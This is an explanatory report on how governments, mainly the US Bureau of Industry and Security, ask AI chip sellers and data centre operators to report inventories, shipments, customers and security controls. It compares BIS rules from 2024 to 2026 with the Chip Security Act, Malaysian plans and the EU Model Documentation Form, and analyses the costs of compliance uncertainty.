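# Standard Reporting Formats for AI Chip Inventories, Access Logs and Security Controls

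## The three kinds of record and the parts of a reporting format

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and people in the trade also call such chips AI chips or GPUs. Developers run large fleets of them to do research, to train models and to operate the finished models in their products, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry's hardware.)

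Governments that want to oversee AI have turned to AI chips partly because chips are easier to find and count than software. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), quoting earlier research, describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But counting chips depends on records kept mostly by private firms. Regulators have begun to ask those firms which chips they hold or ship, who uses them and how the firms protect them. A reporting format is an agreed way of setting out the answers, so that two firms with the same facts file the same report.

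### Who holds the information

No single firm knows everything about an accelerator. Nvidia designs its chips, and a specialist manufacturer fabricates them. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then package the chips into servers (The Jakarta Post, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, 2026), and an exporter, often the server maker itself, ships them abroad. The buyer may run its own data centre or rent space and power for its machines in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. The operator of that building has the floor plan and the door records but may not know what the machines compute. A cloud provider rents out the computing power itself, and its tenant may be working for an end customer whom the provider has never met.

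Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces one such chain. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a US server maker. Aivres sold 32 Nvidia GB200 server racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. By October 2025 the racks were in Jakarta, and the customer for their 2,304 chips was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. Lawyers considered the deal legal.

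Nvidia's sales records would show Aivres as the buyer. Indosat knows where the racks are and who pays for them, and INF Tech knows what it runs on them. Even the "end customer" is not obvious, because INF Tech signed the contract but people from Fudan University reportedly sat in on the negotiations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, faced the same problem when it wrote rules for data centres in January 2025. BIS noted that different parties may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips inside, run the digital security and use the computing power. It told the chip owner to apply for approval, and to name the other firms wherever the owner could not vouch for a fact itself. A separate operator also needed approval.

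A large share of AI computing power is used by companies that don't own it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but owned very little of the hardware. A register of owners would list most of those chips under the companies that rent them to OpenAI, such as Microsoft and Oracle. Just five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at that date, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The remaining owners would be harder to list. According to Epoch AI, they include dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary businesses that buy their own machines.

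### An inventory line, a log event and a control statement

BIS once asked for all three kinds of record in a single document, its January 2025 *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. The guidelines set the conditions for "validated end users", data centre companies that BIS would approve in advance to receive large numbers of chips. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the wider rule that included the guidelines, and in November 2026 it removed this kind of approval, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) recounts. The guidelines are therefore better evidence of what a regulator wanted to know than of what firms can supply.

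An accelerator inventory is a record of which accelerators a firm holds, where they are and in what state. Under the guidelines a company owed BIS a chip account for each facility every February and August. One line of an inventory might read as follows (this sample and the two after it are invented):

> Site JKT-1, hall 2, rack 14 | Nvidia GB200 | 72 chips | installed | owner: Firm A | 30 June 2026

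An access log is a time-stamped record of who entered a facility, used a system or rented computing power. BIS wanted companies to generate logs of usage, including use through outside firms' software interfaces and the tools for adapting a model. A single event could look like this:

> 30 June 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | site JKT-1 | customer C-0412 | user 88 | started a job on 512 chips

A control measure is a safeguard that a firm says it has in place. The guidelines contained dozens, from a ban on windows in server rooms to staff vetting. A firm would describe one of them in a statement such as:

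> Site JKT-1 | roving guard patrol | day and night, all year | in place since 1 March 2026 | outside assessor's last check: 12 May 2026

An inventory line describes a single date, and a second person can check it by walking to the rack. Log events accumulate every second and include customer names, so a firm may not want to send them all to a regulator, for reasons of cost and confidentiality. A control statement is harder to report because it covers a period of time and requires judgement. For example, BIS required either a roving patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. A firm that chose the patrol would have to decide whether it was "in place" on a night when the guard was ill and nobody covered the shift.

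### What a format fixes

Suppose that two firms receive the same spreadsheet from a regulator and each returns this line:

| Product | Quantity | Site | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 32 | Jakarta | Held | 31 October 2025 |

Firm A counts racks, so its entry of 32 means 2,304 chips, the size of the Indosat purchase. Firm B counts chips, so the same entry means 32 chips, less than half a rack. Both firms have filled in the form honestly, but their totals differ by a factor of 72. The word "held" is also ambiguous. An owner may take it to mean every chip it has paid for, while an operator takes it to mean every chip on its premises. A regulator that adds an owner's entry to that of the operator housing its chips will then count those chips twice.

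The first part of a format is its *definitions*. Epoch AI's estimates show why they matter. Its totals are based mostly on chip vendors' revenue, which vendors book when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can pass between delivery and the day a cluster starts work, so a count of delivered chips will differ from a count of working chips even when both are accurate. A format also needs to define its unit. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100s by comparing peak speeds, which turns a million of Google's TPUv7 chips into 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its operations.

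BIS's *Part 743*, the chapter of the export regulations on special reports, defines some terms and leaves others open. For exports of certain sensitive technology, BIS explains in a note that the first transfer to a given recipient counts as one unit, which clarifies what "number of units" means. But its form for vetting chip designers requires manufacturers to state, yes or no, whether the quantity requested is "inconsistent with the entity's size", and leaves them to decide what counts as inconsistent.

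*Required fields* are those a firm must fill in. In the monthly report that BIS introduced with its November 2026 rule, they include the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

*Identifiers* are codes that tie an entry to one particular thing, so that a reader can find the same thing in another record. BIS requires exporters of certain high-performance computers to list serial numbers, which an inspector could match to the machines on site. Chip manufacturers that report their sales to designers give only product names, with a model number "if known", so their reports can be used to total the sales of a product line but not to trace an individual chip. Companies need identifiers too, since one firm may trade under several names.

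*Validation rules* are automatic checks on a report as it arrives. Part 743 contains none, so the working example here comes from European finance, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, describes the checks on that register in *Guidance for interpretation and resolution of ESA error messages* (2025). A technical error leads to rejection of the whole file, while a breach of a business rule or a problem with a company's identifier produces a warning. The regulator wrote the 29-page guide because firms had asked for more detail about the messages they were getting.

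*File type* matters when a computer has to read the report. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, supplies a ready-made file for the same register, and its *Technical description RoI 2026* does not allow firms to reorder the pages or move the tables on them. The last part is the *filing channel*. BIS has an online system for licence applications, and in January 2025 it told applicants to enter the total TPP of each item in a numbered box there. It accepts many of its special reports by email. In March 2026 the regulations still allowed exporters to send one of these reports by fax, or by courier in two copies, with the company's name and address at the top of each page.

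### Duties, security standards and audits

A regulator can impose a duty to report without prescribing a format. Much of Part 743 lists what a report must contain and leaves the layout to the exporter. For the suppliers' register, European lawmakers put the duty and the format in separate laws. Article 28(3) of DORA creates the duty to keep the register, as A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation on Standard Templates for the Register of Information* (2024) explains, and a later law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024), supplies the templates. This separation lets officials fix a badly designed template without reopening the argument over whether firms should report at all.

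Security standards concern what a firm does, not how it describes what it does. The BIS guidelines relied on NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, at the level the government expects of cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. A company could meet every control in that catalogue and still describe its security in a form that no regulator could compare with a rival's. More worryingly, a company with weak security could file a complete and valid report.

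An audit checks whether a report is true. BIS wanted an accredited outside assessor to attest each year that a data centre met the controls, and it reserved the right to audit records and facilities. Researchers who study possible AI treaties distinguish reporting from checking. Scholefield and colleagues treat standardisation, auditing and verification as separate processes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) pairs firms' declarations of their chips with inspectors who visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that declared chips stay where they are.

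A case in Indonesia shows why the pairing matters. Police there searched for Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm that rents space in another company's data centre near Jakarta. They found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no chips, according to an unnamed senior official in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official's account is untested and does not cover what Megaspeed had reported to anyone. But a purchase record for those chips could have passed all of a regulator's validation rules even if the chips were missing.

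### Stocks and flows, filed records and kept ones

In a stock report a firm gives what it holds on a date. In a flow report it gives what moved during a period. Simple arithmetic connects them:

closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

A data centre that starts the half-year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,304, sells 200 and scraps 40 should finish with 12,064. If it reports 11,500, somebody has to account for the other 564. Comparing records in this way and explaining the gap is called reconciliation, and it requires both stock and flow records. A firm that counts its stock only on 1 February and 1 August will miss a batch that arrives in March and leaves in June. A manufacturer's quarterly sales figures record only flows, so they don't show whether the chips are running, broken or still in a warehouse.

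BIS's guidelines for validated end users required companies to report both flows (chips purchased and transferred) and stocks (chips installed, and chips delivered but not yet installed). Companies also had to report "attrition", which covered loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale. Grouping these together does no harm in a single site's records, but it is poorly suited to tracking the world's accelerators, because a failed chip is out of use while a resold chip is still being used by someone else.

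Firms do not send regulators everything they must record. The validated end users would have filed their chip accounts twice a year, but BIS asked them only to generate usage logs, keep their records for five years and produce them on request. The November 2026 rule makes the same division. Some exporters file monthly shipment reports, but they must "obtain and be able to provide" information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule. Filed records have to be compatible with other firms' records when they arrive, whereas records that stay with the firm can use any layout until an inspector asks for them. Leaving records with the firm costs the firm less and keeps its customers' names out of government files, but the inspector may receive logs that nobody designed for comparison.

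Companies already record much of what governments want to know about accelerators, each in whatever form it finds convenient. Would a common format make it clearer to firms what they must report and to regulators what firms hold, and how much would it cost?

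## What governments have asked AI chip suppliers and operators to report

Most of the demands so far have come from BIS, which has changed its approach twice. In September 2024 it proposed that American companies with very large computing clusters notify it every quarter. In January 2025 it set out a twice-yearly chip count for approved data centres. Neither scheme came into use. In November 2026 BIS decided instead that chip sellers must report some shipments every month and find out who will use the chips. Members of Congress, the Malaysian government and the European Union have made demands or plans of their own.

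### Quarterly notices on large clusters

The 2024 proposal grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to find out what the developers of powerful AI models were doing, who held large computing clusters, where the clusters were and how much computing power each contained. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent companies a mandatory survey, which it later called a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It then published its plan for permanent reporting in the Federal Register (2024).

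The plan covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have to notify BIS if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring or building a cluster that had a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. They would also have to notify BIS if they planned to do either within six months. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take nearly 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

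BIS excluded "sparsity", a chip feature that skips zeros and can double the advertised speed, from the calculation, and told companies to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. But it did not specify the bit length of an operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and about twice as many 8-bit ones, so a company would cross the threshold at roughly 101,000 H100s if it counted 16-bit operations and at roughly 51,000 if it counted 8-bit ones. TPP avoids this problem because it accounts for bit length.

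A company would have emailed its plans to BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop.

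BIS said its questions would cover training activities and their protection, ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and anything else relevant to safety or national security. It did not name the fields within each topic. The list left out the location and total power of clusters, although the executive order had specified both. BIS could still have asked about them, since it did not limit itself to the list, but it would specify the format of the answers only in instructions that followed the first email. A company that owned a huge cluster but trained no models could not have confidently prepared its records in advance.

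The lack of a fixed format may have mattered less than it sounds. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. An agency with 15 respondents can call each one when an answer is unclear. A fixed format becomes more valuable as the number of filers grows.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The quarterly notices never began, and only the January 2024 survey produced answers.

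### Twice-yearly accounts from approved data centres

By then BIS had published much more detailed reporting requirements for validated end users (VEUs) in its *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. An approved company would have filed a report on 1 February and 1 August covering itself, its parent companies and its subsidiaries. The report would have included chips bought, installed and lost, chips approved for export to facilities in particular countries, the destination and recipient of each transfer, and the company's total computing power.

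BIS needed the total because it had capped the share of their chips that approved companies could place in certain locations. An American company with worldwide approval could place no more than half of its TPP outside the United States. Companies from a list of favoured countries could place no more than 25% of theirs outside those countries, and no more than 7% in any single unlisted country. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could therefore have put up to 7,000 of them in one such country. An error in the inventory, such as counting broken chips, would have made these limits wrong too.

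The guidelines were drafted less carefully than the caps required. Read literally, they called for a count of installed chips by facility only in the favoured countries, not in those where BIS was most worried about diversion. They called for total computing power in every country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS probably did not intend this difference, and a template with a column for each country would have exposed it before publication.

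Some reports were tied to specific events rather than a fixed schedule. A company with worldwide approval had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. Any approved company had to report theft, loss or tampering in transit within 30 days, and to tell BIS whenever it failed to meet one of the conditions. It also had to disclose investments by companies from Macau or the embargoed countries, apart from holdings under 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.

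For security, BIS had more shared terminology to draw on. It required the NIST 800-53 controls for the federal "FedRAMP High" level and nine more, which it listed by catalogue code. One of these, PE-3(3), means guards at the facility day and night. Codes like this tie a firm's statement to a published definition. An outside assessor had to attest to the controls each year. The assessor had to be recognized by the FedRAMP office and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level.

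The guidelines specified dates, contents and codes for some controls, but no template for the chip account and no file type. Companies never had to test these requirements in practice. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the wider rule and until 15 January 2026 for the rest. BIS abandoned the rule that same May but left the text in place until 19 November 2026, so for 18 months the regulations contained a detailed reporting duty that the agency did not intend to apply.

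### Monthly reports on shipments to five countries

The rule that removed the guidelines is now the main American reporting requirement. BIS says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from China and certain other countries from renting, in third countries, computing power they could not lawfully buy. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning it took effect before BIS had considered public comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

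Section 743.10 of the rule covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk that chips will be diverted. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips there. They can ship without one if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is based in the United States, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they must file monthly reports to do so.

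According to National Law Review (2026), a report must give the basic facts of each sale, such as the parties, their ultimate parents, the product and the quantity. It must also give any additional end users, the product's classification under the export rules and its stock-keeping unit (SKU), the seller's code for that product. A seller could put each of these in a spreadsheet column and should already have most of them in its order system. The ultimate parent is the likely exception, because a customer's invoice address does not show who owns the customer. An SKU does not identify an individual chip, so an inspector with the report could count the chips on the racks but not confirm that they are the ones the seller shipped.

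Reports are due by the first business day of the month after the transaction, so a seller that ships servers on Monday 30 November 2026 must report them by Tuesday 1 December. An exporter that relies on a distributor to name the end users would have little time to correct a mistake.

The reports also cover only part of the trade. A shipment to an Indonesian-owned company in Jakarta needs a licence, so BIS learns of it from the licence application instead. An official would have to combine the reports with the applications to find out how many chips went to Indonesia in a month.

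### Customer checks and the 12 million TPP limit

Another part of the rule, section 744.24, applies to data centres in any foreign country. It concerns companies that are based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there ("restricted companies"). A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

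Under the rule, a data centre adds up the TPP of the chips concerned, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200 chips or five GB200 racks. Counted in 16-bit operations, the 2024 proposal's threshold for clusters was about 130 times higher.

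The 32 racks in the Jakarta deal between Indosat and INF Tech, at 2,592,000 TPP each, come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The seller would now need a licence, and either the Indonesian destination or the Shanghai customer would be enough to require one.

The limit also applies to the combined capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network. If two linked sites each offer 400 H100s to the same Chinese customer, each provides 6.3 million TPP, which is well below the limit, but their combined capacity exceeds it. An operator therefore needs a record of which customers can use which chips across all its sites, as well as an inventory of the chips in each building.

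BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule in a way that requires a separate calculation. In its view, a licence has been necessary since 2023 if a restricted company has remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a restricted company, the customer's 9.5 million TPP is under the new limit, but its 60% share is over the 50% threshold. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents out 1,000, the share is only 10%, but the total of 15.8 million TPP is over the new limit. An operator therefore has to track both figures. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", so each site's history may matter as well as its present use.

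This reporting duty is unusual because BIS does not routinely receive anything. Instead, the seller must hold information on the data centre's customer checks that shows whether restricted persons own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre's operator refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also warn the buyer in writing that a later change of use may need a licence.

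BIS has left the layout of these records to the companies, so a data centre that buys from several server makers may receive a different questionnaire from each about the same customers. Contracts will probably specify some of what a standard format would. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to screen customers' owners, obtain statements about what customers will use the chips for, track the computing power allocated to each customer group, and write contracts that let them audit and suspend customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that some operators will have to renegotiate existing contracts, since the rule also covers customers who train models for a restricted company or supply models to one. The data centre operator may never have heard of the restricted company.

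The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that starts to serve restricted companies above the limit a year after buying its chips needs permission then, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres that already provided such companies with a "significant volume" of computing power, which the rule does not define, must obtain licences by 17 February 2027 to continue.

The rule does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, whereas the abandoned quarterly notices would have covered the largest American clusters. Its legal basis is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and it supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The bill has not become law.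 A company that designs its customer records around section 744.24 takes some risk that a court will narrow the section.

### The recommender-system filing

BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to rank products or posts for their users. A data centre may provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP if they use it only for such systems and the supplier files a report. Holland & Knight describe this as an online report, which would make it the only filing in the rule for which law firms mention a set way to submit it. According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the total TPP provided and the checks the supplier has made.

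A supplier can count chips but can't easily see what a customer runs on them. The exception doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and a social media company may well use the same chips to rank posts and to generate advertisements. The filing therefore depends on what the customer tells the supplier or on usage logs that the supplier doesn't hold.

The exception may also be short-lived. According to BIS's introduction to the rule, operators that serve recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but Katten found that this conflicts with the rule itself. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) also lists the details of the exception among the questions BIS has left open.

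A January 2026 licensing rule requires applicants to give BIS a list of their remote end users who are in any of eight named places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parents are based there. Under section 744.24, by contrast, companies keep the customer information until BIS asks for it.

### A chip-tracking bill, a Malaysian plan and a European form

The Chip Security Act is a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025. Before exporting advanced chips, sellers would have to equip them with a way to verify their location. Sellers would also have to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its licensed location, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. Sellers without such information would not have to report anything.

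The original bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. This inventory of individual chips would need serial numbers or similar identifiers, which the monthly reports lack. Supporters have hoped to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, and a version enacted that way could differ from the May 2025 text.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, with 30 days' notice to the authorities. These notices track the flow of chips out of the country but do not show what is running in Malaysian data centres. The government also plans a disclosure law, but it is not yet binding and the fields it requires could change. For now, a company in Malaysia would do better to prepare the records that its American suppliers will ask for.

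The European Union has approached computing power through the models that use it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and the code includes a Model Documentation Form. Its computing fields cover:

- how long training took, in calendar days and in days of hardware use;
- the total number of operations in training;
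- the energy that training used, in megawatt-hours;
- the computation needed to run the finished model on a benchmark task.

Developers keep the form up to date and hand over the relevant parts when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks.

Unlike most of the American demands, the form specifies a format, with a box for each answer, fixed units and space for the method of measurement. It covers models, though, so an official could not use it to find data centres. A developer that rents its computing power may also need its cloud provider's help to report electricity use, which the provider can measure when the developer can't.

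### Where the demands coincide

BIS's export rules do share some terms. TPP appears in the caps for approved data centres, the monthly reports, the limit on access and the recommender filing. The ultimate parent company appears almost as widely. A server maker could record the TPP of each product and the ultimate parent of each customer once, and use both entries in several documents. However, Holland & Knight read the customer checks as covering control of a company as well as ownership, so a parent-company field that lists only majority shareholders might be adequate for a monthly report but not for a customer check.

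The European form and the 2024 proposal use other units. TPP and operations per second measure how fast chips can work, while the European form contains the total number of operations in a training run. Converting between speed and total operations requires knowing how long the chips ran and how busy they were, and shipment reports include neither figure.

The location detail requested also varies. The chip accounts would have been organised by facility, the monthly reports give an ultimate destination, and the Chip Security Act would track the chip itself. Recording the exact site of every chip is safer than recording only the country, because a company can work out the country from the site but not the reverse.

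The larger problem is that the November 2026 rule, which replaced a requirement to report chip stocks, flows and security controls, covers only flows and customer information. As law firms describe the rule, suppliers and operators do not have to send BIS periodic counts of installed chips or regular statements about guards, staff vetting or network security. BIS will learn that 2,304 chips went to an American company's site in Malaysia in December, but it will not receive a count on the following summary date to check against that figure unless it sends an inspector or asks for one.

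The demands also differ in how fully they specify a format. The 2024 proposal listed topics with deadlines. The chip accounts and the monthly reports have fields, and the recommender filing also has an online channel. Only the European form sets out units and a layout in advance, and it is a document for people to read. The published accounts of these demands describe nothing like the machine-readable templates and automatic checks that European financial regulators use.

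| Demand | Who reports | Chips and computing power | Places, owners and customers | Security | Timing and form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, September 2024 | US developers and cluster holders | Training runs above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Cluster location (in the executive order); ownership of model weights | Protection of training and model weights; safety-test results | Quarterly email, then answers to BIS's questions | Never final; order revoked January 2025 |
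| Validated end-user guidelines, January 2025 | Approved data centre companies | Chips by type and quantity; total computing power; losses | Facility, recipients, restricted investors | NIST 800-53 controls, attested yearly by an outside assessor | Chip account every February and August; usage logs kept for inspection; no template | Never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 |
| Section 743.10 | Sellers shipping to US-owned recipients in five countries | Classification, product, SKU, TPP, quantity | Parties, ultimate parents, destination, end users | None | Monthly; fixed list of fields | In force since 19 November 2026 |
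| Section 744.24 | Sellers, with information from foreign data centres | Access above 12 million TPP | Customers' owners and controllers | None | Records kept and produced on request; no template | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Recommender-system filing | Suppliers using the exception | Total TPP provided | Customer; checks performed | None | Online report | In force, but in conflict with BIS's introduction |
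| Malaysian disclosure law | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Planned |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | Sellers of exported chips | Individual chips | Location and current user | Tampering | Prompt report after an event | Bill of May 2025 |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Developers of general-purpose models | Training time, operations and energy; computation to run the model | No data centre inventory | No data centre controls | Standard form, kept and produced on request | Voluntary; published July 2025 |

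## Compliance uncertainty and how much of it a format can remove

### What firms and regulators don't know

Compliance uncertainty means not knowing what a rule requires, what evidence will satisfy it or how an agency will enforce it. For a company that handles accelerators, it comes down to four questions.

A company may be unsure whether the rules cover it. One in Jakarta that rents floor space to a cloud provider, for example, may not think of itself as being in the chip business. The wording may also be unclear, so that a company knows it must report the chips it "holds" but not whether a tenant's chips count. It may not know what evidence is enough. If a customer writes that it has no Chinese parent company, the data centre has to decide whether to accept the letter, search a company register or hire an investigator. Companies may also be unsure how the regulator will act, since it may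 forgive an honest mistake, fine the company for it or never notice it.

A template most reduces uncertainty about what terms mean, because officials have to choose a meaning when they write the instructions for a column. It can also reduce uncertainty about evidence if it comes with a list of acceptable documents. It helps much less with uncertainty about coverage, which depends on the law behind the form, and hardly at all with uncertainty about enforcement.

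Some of these doubts are about the facts, or about how the law applies to them. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates both from uncertainty about the law itself. He argues that legal uncertainty is a smaller problem than people usually think, since the other two kinds are everywhere. An operator may fully understand a rule about Chinese-owned customers and still not know who owns a customer, and better wording on a form won't solve that problem.

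The regulator is also unsure which companies should have filed and didn't, whether the reports are true, and whether it can compare one report with another. A common format directly helps with comparison. It helps find missing filers only if the regulator has another list to check against, such as sellers' reports that identify buyers by the same company codes. It helps least with establishing whether reports are true, because a false number in the right box will pass an automatic check.

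### Whether to report a tenant's 300 chips

Suppose that a regulator requires data centre operators to report the accelerators "held at each site". One operator's building contains 300 chips that belong to a tenant, and the operator's lawyers can't tell whether they count. Reporting them would cost $30,000, mostly in staff time and in negotiations over a confidentiality clause in the lease. Leaving them out costs nothing unless the regulator expected to see them, in which case the penalty is $100,000. (The figures are invented. Assume for now that the regulator discovers every omission.)

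If *p* is the chance that the regulator expects the chips, then:

expected cost of leaving them out = *p* × $100,000

cost of reporting them = $30,000

An operator that wants to keep its costs down should report if *p* is above 30%. Two operators with identical leases may still decide differently because their lawyers estimate *p* differently. Firm A's lawyer puts it at 40%, so omitting the chips would cost $40,000 on average, and Firm A reports them. Firm B's lawyer puts it at 20%, so omitting them would cost $20,000 on average, and Firm B leaves them out. One firm must be wrong, so either the regulator is missing 300 chips that it wanted from Firm B, or Firm A has spent $30,000 on an entry that nobody wanted and that may duplicate the tenant's own report. An official who reads the two files cannot tell that the difference comes from legal advice rather than from the facilities.

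Then the regulator publishes a template with a column for each chip's owner and a note that operators must list every chip on the premises, including tenants' chips. The tenants list their chips too, under the operator's site code. Both firms now report their tenants' chips, and the regulator can match those entries to the tenants' own. If the note had excluded tenants' chips, neither firm would have reported them, and the two firms' files would still have been comparable.

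Before the template comes out, the firms don't know what the note will require. Firm A sees a 40% chance of having to pay $30,000, so its expected cost is $12,000. Firm B's expected cost is $6,000.

| | Chance that the regulator expects the chips | Choice without a template | Expected cost without a template | Expected cost with one | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40% | Report | $30,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
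| Firm B | 20% | Leave out | $20,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |

The saving peaks at $21,000 for a firm exactly at the 30% tipping point and falls to zero for a firm that already knows the answer. A template therefore saves the most on points where competent lawyers disagree.

The firms save money only if the template excuses them from reporting. If the template includes tenants' chips, Firm A pays the $30,000 it would have paid anyway. Firm B pays $30,000 to remove a risk worth $20,000, so it might reasonably prefer the vague rule.

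If the regulator instead discovers only one omission in four, leaving the chips out costs at most $25,000 on average, even for a firm that is certain it should report them. A firm that cares only about money will leave them out, however clear the template is.

### Why vague rules cause both over-compliance and under-compliance

The two firms' mistakes illustrate a well-known result in the economics of law. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) argued that an uncertain standard can make people comply too much or too little. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) set out the mathematics, using the example of a railway whose sparks may burn neighbouring fields.

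The railway chooses a level of risk, *x*. Running more trains or spending less on spark prevention raises its profits, but it also raises the expected harm to its neighbours, *L*(*x*). A court will later decide how much risk the law permitted. The railway knows only the odds, so *F*(*x*) stands for the chance that the court will find it liable at a given level of risk. If a liable railway pays for all the harm, its gain from going slightly beyond the socially ideal level *x\** is:

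[1 − *F*(*x\**)] × *L*′(*x\**) − *F*′(*x\**) × *L*(*x\**)

Here *L*′ is the extra harm from one more step of risk, and *F*′ is the extra chance of liability. The railway has a reason to be careless, because it may escape paying for the extra harm (the first half of the formula). It also has a reason to be cautious, because a small improvement also lowers its chance of paying for all the harm (the second half).

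Suppose the harm at the ideal level is $1 million, one more step adds $100,000, and the chance of liability is 50%. If that step also raises the chance of liability by 10 percentage points, the formula gives $50,000 − $100,000 = −$50,000, and the railway will be more careful than it should be. If the law is so vague that the step raises the chance by only two points, the result is $50,000 − $20,000 = $30,000, and the railway will be too careless. A regulator that makes a very vague reporting rule somewhat less vague might therefore cause firms that reported too little to report too much.

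The result also depends on whether the penalty is large from the first breach or grows from near zero. If a liable railway pays only for the harm beyond what the law permitted, a slight breach costs it almost nothing. The railway then has no reason to take more care than the law requires, and Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty leads only to under-compliance.

US export penalties look more like the version in which a slight breach is expensive. The statutory maximum is twice the value of the transactions, so a seller that ships without a required licence can be fined on the whole shipment, even if the breach was slight. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), for sending machines to South Korea for further assembly and then on to a blacklisted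 Chinese chipmaker without a licence. BIS rejected reasoning borrowed from customs law. Sellers who remember that case will probably turn away some lawful customers whose ownership is hard to establish.

In the model, a firm makes a single choice and is indifferent to risk, but a company filling in a report makes dozens of choices and may be very afraid of a scandal. The model is therefore good evidence that both kinds of error will occur, but weaker evidence about which will be more common.

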